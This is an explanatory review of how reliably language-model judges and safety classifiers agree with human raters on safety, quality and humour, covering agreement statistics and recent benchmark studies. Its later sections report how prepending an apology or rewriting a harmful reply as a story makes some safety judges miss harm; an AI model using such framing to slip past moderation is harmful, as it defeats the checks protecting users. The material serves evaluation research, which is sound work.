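# How reliably language models judge safety, literary quality and humour

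## What a model judge does and how its agreement with people is measured

A model judge is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that scores a text or chooses between texts. Researchers call the practice LLM-as-a-judge. Its main appeal is that it is faster and cheaper than human grading. A model can grade thousands of answers in an afternoon. Developers use model judges to compare chatbots and to catch output that breaks a safety policy. They also use the judgments as rewards when training other models, which affects what those models write.

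Developers ask these judges to decide whether a reply breaks a safety policy, which means applying written rules. They also ask whether a story is well written or a joke is funny, which is a matter of taste, and people who share a taste often can't put it into words. A judge might do well on one of these questions and badly on another. The usual statistical measures can make the same judge look excellent or poor, so finding out how well it does takes some care.

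### From prompt to verdict

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a general scheme for how a model judge works. The judge receives an instruction and the text or texts to judge. The instruction contains the original task (such as the question a chatbot had to answer) and a protocol that fixes the form of the verdict. It may also contain a rubric (written criteria) or a reference, such as a correct answer or an expert's report. The judge then writes a verdict, sometimes with an explanation, and a program extracts the verdict from that text.

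A pointwise judge gives a single text a score or a label such as "unsafe". A pairwise judge picks the better of two texts or calls a tie, and a listwise judge ranks several at once. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic study of the practice, describes the trade-off between pointwise and pairwise judging. The number of pairs grows quickly (100 texts make 4,950 pairs), while single scores can miss a small difference between two good answers and tend to shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise verdicts are also affected by the order of the texts. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two very similar answers and then reversed their order, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. To address this, they ran every comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

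Reference material can affect a judge's accuracy more than the choice of model does. In one dataset used by Chen and colleagues, the task is to judge whether the final answer of a long piece of reasoning is correct. GPT-4o-mini was right 40% of the time unaided and 80% of the time with reference material in the prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much newer model, went from 60% to 89%. This kind of help isn't available for judging humour, because nobody can write such an answer key for a joke.

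### Zero-shot judges and reward models

A zero-shot judge is a general-purpose model that judges from a prompt alone, with no training on human verdicts for the task. Anyone can change its criteria by rewriting the prompt. Most published tests are of zero-shot judges.

A reward model is trained on human choices. The simpler kind is a sequence classifier, a network that outputs a single number instead of words. It learns from pairs of texts in which a person chose one. Training usually treats the probability that a person prefers text A to text B as a logistic function of score(A) − score(B), and adjusts the network until the chosen texts tend to get higher scores. The finished model scores each text separately, and the text with the higher score wins, as described in *JudgeBench* (2024), a test built from hard pairs with objectively right answers. The model can't favor the first of two texts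 because it never sees them together. It also gives no reasons, and new criteria generally require new human choices and more training.

A generative reward model also learns from human choices but writes out reasons before its verdict. It is closely related to a broader group of models trained specifically to judge. *FairJudge* (2026) lists several, including Prometheus and Auto-J, which take an explicit rubric as part of their input.

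Developers can use a judge's verdicts as training rewards. The model being trained writes several answers to a prompt, the judge scores them or picks a winner, and the training algorithm makes the favored answers more likely. Some developers first collect many of the judge's choices and train a reward model on them. Much of the noise from the judge's random errors averages out over many examples, but the model being trained learns any error that always points the same way.

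### Agreement, with and without chance

The plainest measure is accuracy, or raw agreement: the share of items on which the judge's label matches the human one. Its flaw is that two raters can match often without either of them looking at the text. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random while keeping the same proportion of each label. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level.

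Suppose a judge and a human each mark 5 of 100 chatbot responses unsafe, but they have only 1 of those in common. Both call 91 responses safe, so they agree on 92 of the 100. By chance they would agree on 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.5%, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.16. If they each marked half of the responses unsafe and still agreed on 92, chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.84. In the first example, a judge that marked everything safe would agree with the human on 95% of responses, more than the original judge did, but its kappa would be 0.

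Statisticians call this the paradox of high agreement and low kappa, and researchers disagree about how to handle it. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits κ for its lopsided validation sets and reports alternatives, including PABAK, which is 2p_o − 1 when there are two labels and equals 0.84 for both examples above. PABAK seems the wrong fix for a safety filter, because it hides that the judge missed four of the five responses the human had flagged. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) more usefully reports raw agreement beside the corrected figures. Where the rare label is the one that matters, the share of human-flagged items that the judge also caught should be reported with them.

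Krippendorff's alpha (α) extends the idea to any number of raters and to ordered scales, where a 4 against a 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so it too is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for anything worse than chance.

Rank correlation measures only how closely the judge and the human agree on the order of the texts. Spearman's ρ correlates the two sets of ranks, and Kendall's τ compares the number of pairs in the same order with the number in opposite order. Neither measure detects a judge that is uniformly harsh. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical judge that scores every answer 0.3 points below the human mark, and so has an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of 0.95 but a κ of only 0.45.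 Such harshness does no harm when the job is to rank short stories, but it would make a safety filter with a fixed cut-off block acceptable text. A ρ of 0.5 on one task and a κ of 0.5 on another therefore don't represent the same level of performance.

### The "over 80%" figure

The best-known agreement figure comes from Zheng and colleagues. They collected answers from six chatbots to 80 two-turn questions (MT-Bench) and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, vote on which of two answers was better. GPT-4, also judging answers in pairs, agreed with these people 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement among the people themselves. The paper concludes that strong judges reach over 80% agreement and so match humans, and people have since cited this to justify using model judges in general.

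The figure excludes ties, including every case in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped, which leaves 859 of 1,343 votes on first-turn questions. With ties counted, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. The paper also says that it largely neglects safety and treats creativity as part of one overall preference, so it offers no separate evidence on either.

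Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in March and April 2026, with 21 judges from nine providers. The newest included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with their reasoning modes switched off or held to a minimum. On MT-Bench the judges' raw agreement ranged from 79% to 85%, but κ was only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement, which is the paper's explanation for the gap, can't account for all of it. For 85% agreement to give a κ of 0.48, chance agreement would have to be about 71%, and on a test with three balanced outcomes it is nearer a third. Ties are again the more likely cause, since the percentages exclude comparisons that people called a tie while κ seems to include them. The 2023 numbers fit this explanation. With ties counted, GPT-4's 66% agreement, against chance agreement of one third, gives a κ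 of about 0.49, and the same calculation for two humans gives roughly 0.45.

The claim that model judges match people on MT-Bench holds up, but not the impression that everyone agrees most of the time. MT-Bench also barely separates good judges from poor ones. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on it, but 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively right. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.875 on JudgeBench.

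### The human ceiling

People disagree among themselves, and that limits how well any judge can score against them. Psychological testing has a standard treatment of the problem. Call a set of ratings reliable to the extent that the variation in it reflects real differences between texts and not the accident of who did the rating. Then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(human reliability × judge reliability)

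*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses this square root as the ceiling when comparing neural networks with people who judged whether images were authentic. If human reliability is 0.4, even a judge with a true correlation of 1 and no noise of its own reaches only √0.4, or about 0.63. Averaging three such raters raises the reliability to about 0.67 and the ceiling to 0.82. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of judges that rate AI's performance on occupational tasks, the averaged human ratings had an estimated reliability of only 0.093, which would cap the correlation near 0.30.

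Many papers use the agreement between two humans as the ceiling instead. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, shows that this ceiling is too low. In simulations with very noisy raters, two raters agreed with each other at 0.48, on a version of kappa that penalizes large misses more heavily. A scorer that always gave the true score agreed with the average of the two at 0.80. Uto also derives a middle figure, 0.56 in these simulations, for a scorer exactly as noisy as one human. A judge can beat human–human agreement, as GPT-4 did, just by consistently picking the answer most people prefer. If 80% of people prefer answer A, two random people agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a judge that always picks A agrees with a random person 80% of the time.

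The formula assumes that each text has one true score and that each disagreement is independent error. If judge and human share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, their errors are no longer independent and the observed correlation can exceed the supposed ceiling. The assumption of a single true score is even weaker for matters of taste. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), all seven human raters agreed that response A was more hedged and response B more direct, but they split two to five on which was better overall because they weighed caution and directness differently. Averaging more raters would estimate the majority view more precisely, but it would not show that the minority was wrong.

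For the same reason, the choice of human standard can greatly change the result. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items and with the majority of experts on 51%.

### Consistency, agreement and validity

Consistency, agreement and validity are easy to confuse. A judge is consistent if it repeats its verdict when nothing relevant has changed. It agrees with people if its labels match theirs. It is valid if its verdicts depend on the attribute people meant to measure, and not on something that happens to accompany it.

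Norman and colleagues found judges that were repeatable but had little of the other properties. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, gave nearly identical verdicts on repeated runs of MT-Bench. Its test–retest reliability was 0.992, the highest of any judge tested on it. It also had the worst position bias of all 21 judges, changing its verdict on 19% of pairs when the order of the answers was reversed. On JudgeBench it changed its verdict on 37% of pairs, and its κ was 0.289. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Repeated runs of one prompt don't test self-consistency in the more demanding sense, which requires the verdict to stay the same when the order, wording or language changes but the meaning doesn't.

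Agreement between different model judges doesn't guarantee agreement with people either. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro graded legal analyses alongside three senior law students. On how thorough each step of the analysis was, the models agreed with each other (α = 0.41) far more than the students did (α = 0.09), but each model's correlation with the students' average was only 0.16 to 0.33. The paper concludes that the models share a pattern of judgement that differs from the human one. That may be right, but the students' low agreement also limits how high these correlations could be. If α is taken as a rough reliability for one student, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23, and the highest correlation a judge could be expected to reach with it is about 0.48. Given that limit, GPT-5.5's 0.33 is a fair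 result, while Claude Opus 4.7's 0.16 is still weak.

In that study, agreement also depended on the level at which it was measured. Judges and students ranked the three prompting methods in the same order, although they matched only weakly on individual analyses. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) notes that model training depends on individual verdicts as much as on aggregate agreement. A judge that can tell which of two chatbots is better on average may still be a poor source of rewards for single answers.

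Reliability figures also depend on the texts being judged, not only on the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists and computed a common reliability coefficient. It was 0.5223, almost the same as the 0.5231 for error-free marks. In simulation, with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, the coefficient rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied in quality. Any judge, human or model, will therefore look unreliable on a set of similarly decent stories.

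### Comparing one attribute with another

Two percentages from two papers are therefore not enough to show that models judge safety better than humor. Both papers must use the same judges, format and measure. The judges matter because their rankings can change between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. The pairs being compared must also be equally hard, because Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the quality gap between the two chatbots widened. Finally, someone must have measured how often people agree with each other on each attribute, since that sets the ceiling for a model's agreement with them.

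No large study meets all four conditions. The closest broad study is JUDGE-BENCH (unrelated to JudgeBench), described in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* by Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024). They tested 11 models from 2024 on 20 datasets that already had human labels. They used the original instructions to the human raters as the prompt where these were still available. The table gives results for GPT-4o, the best judge overall. The last column is their estimate of the human ceiling, which is the agreement between one rater and the group.

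| What people judged | Measure | GPT-4o | One person against the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic or rule-evading prompts (ToxicChat) | κ | 0.49 | no estimate |
| Severity of medical queries and risk of the answers (Medical-safety) | κ | 0.01 | no estimate |
| Safety of chatbot replies (DICES-990) | κ | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| Quality of recipes | ρ | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Quality of news summaries (NewsRoom) | ρ | 0.59 | 0.62 |
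| Quality of replies in conversation (Topical Chat) | ρ | 0.26 | 0.56 |

Agreement appears lowest on safety, but much of that is due to how the tests were set up. GPT-4o gave a usable answer to only about a third of the medical items, often offering advice where the prompt asked for a label. The researchers replaced each missing verdict with a random one, which pushes κ toward zero. In the DICES data, the human raters barely agreed among themselves (α = 0.14). The models did answer there, but they chose "unsafe" or "unsure" over "safe" so often that their agreement with the raters fell below chance. That looks like a real difference in threshold, and explaining safety more fully in the prompt did not remove it. On one DICES set, the longer prompt lowered Llama 3.1 70B's agreement from −0.13 to −0.36.

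The recipe score of 0.78 can exceed the supposed ceiling of 0.65 because that ceiling measures how well one person's noisy ratings agree with the group's. A more consistent judge can agree with the group more closely. Across the graded datasets, the models agreed more closely with non-expert raters than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts and models both rely on surface features.

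JUDGE-BENCH uses the same judges on every dataset, but it reports κ for some and ρ for others, does not match the datasets for difficulty, and has a ceiling for only some of them. None of the 20 datasets contains fiction or jokes. The closest attribute to either is how engaging a chat reply is, and every model's ratings of that correlated weakly with people's.

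## How judges label policy violations, and how often people agree

On JUDGE-BENCH, GPT-4o agreed with people less about safety than about recipes. Model judges look much better in several checks from 2026, where people and models answered the same narrow question about each text, such as whether a reply contains harmful content. Kappa was mostly between 0.7 and 0.9, roughly the level of agreement between people on such questions. Much of the difference comes from what the raters had to decide and which texts they saw.

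### Category and severity first, then the policy

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, split a safety verdict into two steps. The judge first estimates which category of harm a text falls under, if any, and how severe it is. It then applies the policy, which determines which combinations of category and severity are unsafe. In symbols:

f(x | s) = g(h(x), s)

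Here f is the verdict, x is the text and s is the policy. The function h estimates category and severity, and g turns that estimate into "safe" or "unsafe".

The policy in their experiments resembles those of large AI companies and covers misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. A text is unsafe if it is high-severity in at least one of these categories. Neutral information counts as low severity, except under child sexual exploitation, where all content counts as high severity.

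The worked example is the sentence "women have historically been discriminated against". The first step puts it in the violence and hate category because it is about discrimination, and gives it a low severity because it only states a fact. The second step applies a policy that treats only high-severity content as unsafe, so the verdict is "safe". A text arguing that the discrimination was right would be in the same category but have a high severity, so the verdict would be "unsafe". A bread recipe fits no category, so it is safe whatever the severity rule. Under a stricter policy that forbade any mention of a category, the original sentence would become unsafe with the same category and severity, but real judges often fail to change their verdict when the policy changes this way.

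These experiments don't show whether the judge follows the two steps, because the prompt asks for "YES-UNSAFE" or "NO-SAFE" and forbids any explanation. The human labels do come from two steps. Annotators recorded the category and severity of each text, and the researchers then used a rule to derive the label from those.

The split is still useful because the steps can fail separately. A judge that can't interpret a slang word can't put the text in the right category, however well it applies the policy. To test this, Alloula and colleagues collected 194 English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024, close to the training cutoff of many of their judges. One prompt used "learn Chinese", sports slang that tells a player they are bad enough to be sent to play in China. Adding a short explanation of the new term raised the judges' F1 score by an average of 0.06, or about 10%.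 F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that people also flagged, with recall, the share of human-flagged texts that the judge also flagged. An irrelevant explanation made little difference. Explanations of local terms gave no consistent benefit on a second set of prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, probably because most of the judges could already interpret those terms.

Some judges return a verdict on each rule instead of a single label. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a model to follow a short list of rules and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check its answers. The judge marked each rule "not applicable", "followed" or "violated", and also recorded whether the answer was helpful. "Not applicable" corresponds to "no category" in the two-step account. Under the harm rule, an answer to a request with a harmful element had to decline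 that part openly and still help with anything legitimate. An answer received a reward of 1 if it violated no rules, was helpful and, for math and coding problems, was correct. Any other answer received 0. Separate verdicts make it easier to find out which rule a judge and a person disagree about.

### General-purpose judges and safety classifiers

A developer can get safety verdicts from a general-purpose model with the policy in its prompt, or from a safety classifier, which is a model that someone has trained specifically on examples of safe and unsafe text. Alloula and colleagues tested ten general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, and three classifiers:

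- Llama Guard 4, from Meta, is a cut-down version of the general model Llama 4 Scout. Meta trained it on labeled prompts and replies from earlier versions of Llama Guard, and added images and text in several languages.
- Nemotron Safety Guard, from NVIDIA, is a small Llama model fine-tuned on a partly synthetic multilingual collection of safe and unsafe examples.
- gpt-oss-safeguard, from OpenAI, started as a reasoning model. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train it to label texts according to a policy.

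Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard, both from 2024, are other well-known classifiers. WildGuard also labels whether a reply is a refusal.

Like general-purpose judges, the three classifiers in the test take a policy in the prompt and write their label as text, so the main difference is their training. At 8 to 20 billion parameters, they are also small enough to run on every message. But training can tie a classifier to a particular definition of unsafe content. Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron did worse than most general-purpose models when the policy was unfamiliar.

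General-purpose models sometimes fail in a different way, by giving no verdict. Content filtering stopped Claude Sonnet 4.5 from returning a usable label on more than 10% of the items in Sorry-Bench, a public set of unsafe requests with chatbot replies, and the researchers left the model out of that test. GPT-4o had similar trouble with the medical items in JUDGE-BENCH. A judge that gives no verdict on the most alarming texts is a problem for a safety filter, even if it labels the rest very accurately.

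Training on verdicts seems to make judges more accurate. To test whether judges could tell when a model should comply, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gave them 450 prompts, each with four replies, and asked them to pick the correct one. Random guessing would score 25%. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with only 8 billion parameters, scored 96.7%, while the much larger general-purpose models Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.5% and 88.1%. Skywork-Reward-V2 is a general reward model, not a safety classifier, and it only had to rank the replies, so the test doesn't show how well it would work as a filter with a fixed cut-off.

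Safety was also one of the easier subjects on this benchmark, ranking first or second among six domains for all three of these models. Claude Opus 4 scored only 41.9% on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

### Three checks against human labels

RewardBench 2 compares judges' verdicts with answers that the researchers had verified. Three other papers from 2026 compare them with the verdicts of independent human raters. All three use a model judge to measure how often other models misbehave, and checked the judge on a sample before relying on it.

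*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that accept text, images, audio and video. For each reply, five judges (Qwen-Max, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3) voted on whether the tested model had understood the input, whether its reply was harmful and whether it had refused. Three trained annotators labeled 500 of the replies, and the researchers compared the annotators' majority vote with the judges'.

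*IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) studied persuasive requests for harmful content in four Indian languages. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received the usage policy of the model under test and scored each reply from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Native speakers scored 100 replies in each language using the same policy and scale. For the yes-or-no comparison, a score of 3 or more counted as unsafe.

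*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before the final answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored both the reasoning and the answer from 1 to 5 on twenty safety principles, such as privacy and child safety. Three people did the same for 80 samples. A score of 4 or more counted as unsafe.

| What people labeled | Judge–human κ | Human–human κ |
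|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues: reply is harmful | 0.78 | 0.84 (not split by question) |
| Pan and colleagues: reply is a refusal | 0.83 | 0.84 (not split by question) |
| Mondal and colleagues: unsafe reply in Hindi | 0.84 | not reported |
| Mondal and colleagues: unsafe reply in Marathi | 0.81 | not reported |
| Mondal and colleagues: unsafe reply in Bengali | 0.84 or 0.89 | not reported |
| Mondal and colleagues: unsafe reply in Punjabi | 1.00 | not reported |
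| Li and colleagues: unsafe reasoning | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Li and colleagues: unsafe final answer | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Omni-SafetyBench reports a headline accuracy of 92.2% and a kappa of 0.82, which is higher than the table suggests. These figures average all three questions, including whether the tested model understood the input, which isn't a safety judgement. On harm alone, accuracy was 89.6%. The comparison with the human figure of 0.84 also slightly favours the judges, because they had to match the majority of three people, which is easier than matching one person.

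Pan and colleagues attributed 61.5% of the disagreements about harm to borderline severity, 25.6% to cultural context and 12.8% to plain mistakes by the judges. Of the two steps, estimating severity therefore accounts for most of the disagreements. The exact shares are uncertain, however, because the breakdown covers 39 cases, while an accuracy of 89.6% on 500 replies implies 52 disagreements.

IndicSafeEval gives different figures for Bengali in its text and its table, so both appear above. In every language, its judge rated more attacks as successful (replies scoring 4 or 5) than people did. The gap was 4 to 8 percentage points, and the average success rate was 73% for the judge and 67% for people. The models in JUDGE-BENCH erred in the same direction on the DICES conversations. The five-judge panel in Omni-SafetyBench showed hardly any bias in either direction, with a precision of 0.87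 and a recall of about 0.89.

The judges in *Chain of Risk* agreed with people more closely than people agreed with each other, on kappa and on the paper's two other measures. Part of this agreement is easy to reach, because every text receives a score on all twenty principles and most texts have nothing to do with most of them. For example, a question about hacking clearly doesn't concern environmental safety. Kappa removes only some of this advantage, because recognizing which principles are relevant still counts as agreement.

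These two judges agreed with each other (kappa 0.72 on reasoning and 0.75 on answers) about as well as they agreed with people. That is reassuring, since it was not the case in the study of legal analyses. But two models trained under similar policies could share a mistake, and only human labels would reveal it.

All three checks are small. On 100 replies, a kappa of 0.84 has a margin of error of roughly 0.1, so the differences between the Indian languages mean little. The researchers were also validating their own judges. A team that got a poor result would probably change the prompt or the judge before publishing, which would make published agreement somewhat too high. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better.

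### Why agreement is high

One reason is that the policy is written down. Written policies seem to make human raters more consistent, and the raters in IndicSafeEval and *Chain of Risk* had the same scoring guidelines as the judges. Seeing the policy may matter less for the judges than one would expect. Alloula and colleagues found that removing the policy from the prompt changed accuracy by only about two percentage points. They attribute this to the policy being close to what the models had already learned, since the large AI companies' policies have much in common. For example, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others helped develop a shared list of 13 hazard categories.

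Refusals are also easy to recognize. A reply that declines to help usually does so in its first sentence, and a judge can notice this without estimating how dangerous the requested information would be. In Omni-SafetyBench, agreement on refusals was higher than agreement on harm. The safety questions in RewardBench 2 are easier to judge for the same reason. In each set of four replies, the right choice is the only one that doesn't comply. The researchers also tried to avoid cases where users might reasonably disagree about what a model should do.

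Few of the replies in IndicSafeEval were borderline. Across the five main models tested, the judge gave between 78% and 89% of replies either a 1 or a score of 4 or 5. When most replies are clear refusals or clear violations, two raters will agree on most of them even if they disagree on the rest.

The yes-or-no label hides much of the remaining disagreement because it doesn't record how severe a violation is. If a judge gives a 5 to every reply that a person gives a 4, they never agree on the score but always agree that the reply is unsafe. In IndicSafeEval, kappa was lower on the five-point scale than on the yes-or-no label in all four languages, falling from 0.84 to 0.70 in Hindi and from 0.81 to 0.73 in Marathi. Lower agreement on severity doesn't matter for a filter that only has to block or allow replies, but it matters when testing whether a new model's violations are milder than the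 old one's.

Lastly, people agree with each other about these texts, so the judge has a clear human verdict to match. The kappa between human raters was 0.84 in Omni-SafetyBench and 0.62 to 0.68 in *Chain of Risk*. Raters barely agreed about the DICES conversations, so judges had no clear verdict to match there.

### Harder texts and rarer violations

Agreement drops when researchers choose texts close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. The multilingual set that Alloula and colleagues used contains 779 prompts with replies, and its safe prompts are designed to resemble unsafe ones. Across this set, the slang set and Sorry-Bench, the average judge had a balanced accuracy of 66% to 78%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of unsafe texts that the judge flags and the share of safe texts that it passes, so a coin flip scores 50%. If safe and unsafe texts were equally common, 66% to 78%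 would correspond to a kappa of 0.31 to 0.56.

Some weak judges, such as a model with 3 billion parameters, lower these averages. No judge was best throughout. Claude 3.5 Haiku was among the worst on the multilingual prompts but had the highest F1 score on the new slang. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first in Korean and seventh in Japanese. On the multilingual set, balanced accuracy was 67% for users' requests and 73% for the replies, perhaps because a request often leaves the user's purpose unclear. It is hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from the judges' errors without a figure for how often the annotators agreed with each other.

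Ordinary use presents the opposite difficulty, because violations are rare. The replies in Omni-SafetyBench all answer harmful requests, and about 43% of those in Pan and colleagues' sample were harmful, as calculated from the accuracy, precision and F1 they report. The judges caught about 89% of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless ones. Suppose a filter with the same error rates checks 10,000 chatbot replies, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 89 of them but also flags about 990 harmless replies, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. Kappa also falls, from 0.78 to about 0.14, as it usually does when one label is rare. The false alarm rate would probably be lower in practice, since most everyday conversation is clearly harmless, but none of the three checks measured the rate in ordinary use.

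## Where safety verdicts become unreliable

The checks with the highest agreement mostly involved overt harms, clear refusals and policies close to what the judges had learned in training. Judges do worse when a reply's wording is misleading, the harm isn't obvious, or the policy is unfamiliar.

### Apologies, stories and alarming words

Refusals often begin with an apology, and an apology alone can mislead a judge. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) put an apology in front of chatbot replies and changed nothing else. One reply was a set of tweets claiming that planes spray the sky with unknown substances. The altered version apologized that the chatbot could not respond, then gave the same tweets.

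They asked 11 judges, mostly from 2024, which version was safer. The correct answer was a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the apologetic version won minus the percentage it lost, so an unbiased judge scores 0. GPT-4 Turbo scored 97, GPT-4o 83 and Claude 3 Haiku 67. Command R Plus was almost unbiased at −2, but the smaller Command R scored −49, which means it chose the version without an apology more often.

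This test exaggerates the practical effect, because the apology is the only difference between the two texts. In a more realistic test, the researchers compared replies from two different models, then added apologies to one model's replies. That model's win rate rose by 15 percentage points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 13 with GPT-4o and 10 with Claude 3 Haiku. Shifts of that size could reverse the ranking of two similar models. The order of the replies mattered even more for some judges. With Claude 3 Haiku as the judge, win rates moved 29 points toward the second reply.

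Length had little effect. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant used a model to lengthen replies without changing their meaning. GPT-4 Turbo marked the longer version down when the two texts were otherwise the same (a score of −25), but in the realistic test no judge's win rates moved by more than 2 points. The researchers suggest that earlier studies found a preference for long answers partly because the longer answers were also better.

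The judges agreed with the majority of three human raters on 62% to 71% of pairs, and those that agreed more often were not reliably less affected by apologies. A panel of three judges, chosen partly because their biases pointed in opposite directions, was more robust than most single judges, but apologies and the order within each pair still affected it.

Changing the style of a whole reply can have a similar effect. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four safety classifiers on 100 replies, half of them harmful. A model rewrote each reply as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. New human labels for the rewritten replies matched the original labels at least 99% of the time, but the story versions had a large effect on some of the classifiers.

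| Classifier | Harmful replies missed, original | Harmful replies missed, as stories |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% |

Llama Guard 3 missed no more harm in stories, but its false alarms rose from 12% to 18%. There were only 50 harmful replies, so WildGuard's increase amounts to five replies, but HarmBench's is twelve. Bulleted lists slightly improved the accuracy of all four classifiers. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit based on 6,642 human-verified labels, found that judges are also unreliable at scoring deliberate attacks on a model's safety training.

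Single words can cause errors too. In the error analysis for *GLiGuard* (2026), the main source of false alarms was dangerous-sounding words used in harmless contexts. Models can also miss hostile statements that contain no such word. In one example from *Safety-Flag* (2026), the small open model OLMo-2-7B rated as safe a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. But some apparent errors are disputes about the human labels. One benchmark used in *GLiGuard* labeled a person's account of falling off a bicycle as unsafe.

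*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) measured how often models flagged randomly selected posts, of which people flagged only 2.4%. Gemma 3 flagged 28% or 55% of them, depending on the kind of examples in its prompt, and Llama 4 flagged 23% or 49%. Even at the 28% rate, at most about one in twelve of Gemma 3's flags could be correct. Gemini 3.5 flagged fewer than 6% of the posts in every version of the test, so a high false alarm rate isn't inevitable.

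### Harm that doesn't look harmful

A reply can be unsafe without any alarming language, for example if it predicts someone's credit score without warning that the prediction may be wrong. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, by Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, compares such replies with replies to requests about violence and other overt harms.

The researchers collected 300 requests for advice in regulated fields or for automated decisions, such as whether to hire an applicant, and another 56 about violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. GPT-4o-mini answered them all, and Google Translate turned the English requests and replies into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Six judges then gave yes-or-no answers on whether each reply refused the request, was safe, was helpful, explained its decision, gave warnings and took account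 of the user's culture. The table shows how consistent each judge was across languages on the safety question.

| Judge | Advice: raw agreement | Advice: α | Violence: raw agreement | Violence: α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.3% | 0.46 | 94.7% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | undefined | 84.6% | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 0.58 | 93.8% | 0.76 |
| Command A | 98.7% | 0.09 | 94.6% | 0.37 |
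| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.1% | 0.51 | 97.4% | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.8% | 0.29 | 95.5% | 0.75 |

Command A's verdicts on advice look almost perfectly consistent by one measure and close to random by the other because it gave nearly every reply the same label, presumably "safe". If the two figures are based on average pairwise agreement, they imply that the rarer label made up about 0.7% of its verdicts, or roughly 13 of 1,800. Had those 13 been scattered at random across replies and languages, its verdicts would still have matched 98.5% of the time, barely below the actual 98.7%. When Command A gave a reply the rarer label in one language, it usually gave the same reply the common label in the others.

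Raw agreement and alpha rank the judges differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 has the lowest raw agreement on advice but the highest alpha, because it used both labels often and its choice depended more on the reply. GPT-4o-mini, which had written all the replies, gave every piece of advice the same safety verdict in every language. Its verdicts were perfectly consistent, but alpha is undefined when only one label occurs, and the consistency doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini can recognize unsafe advice.

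The judges were more consistent about features visible in the text. On the violence set, alpha for refusals ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. On advice, alpha for whether the reply explained its decision was at least 0.63 for every judge. They were much less consistent about cultural sensitivity, for which alpha fell as low as 0.02 on the violence set. Judges could also be inconsistent about missing content. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, called the English original of a reply safe but called its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings.

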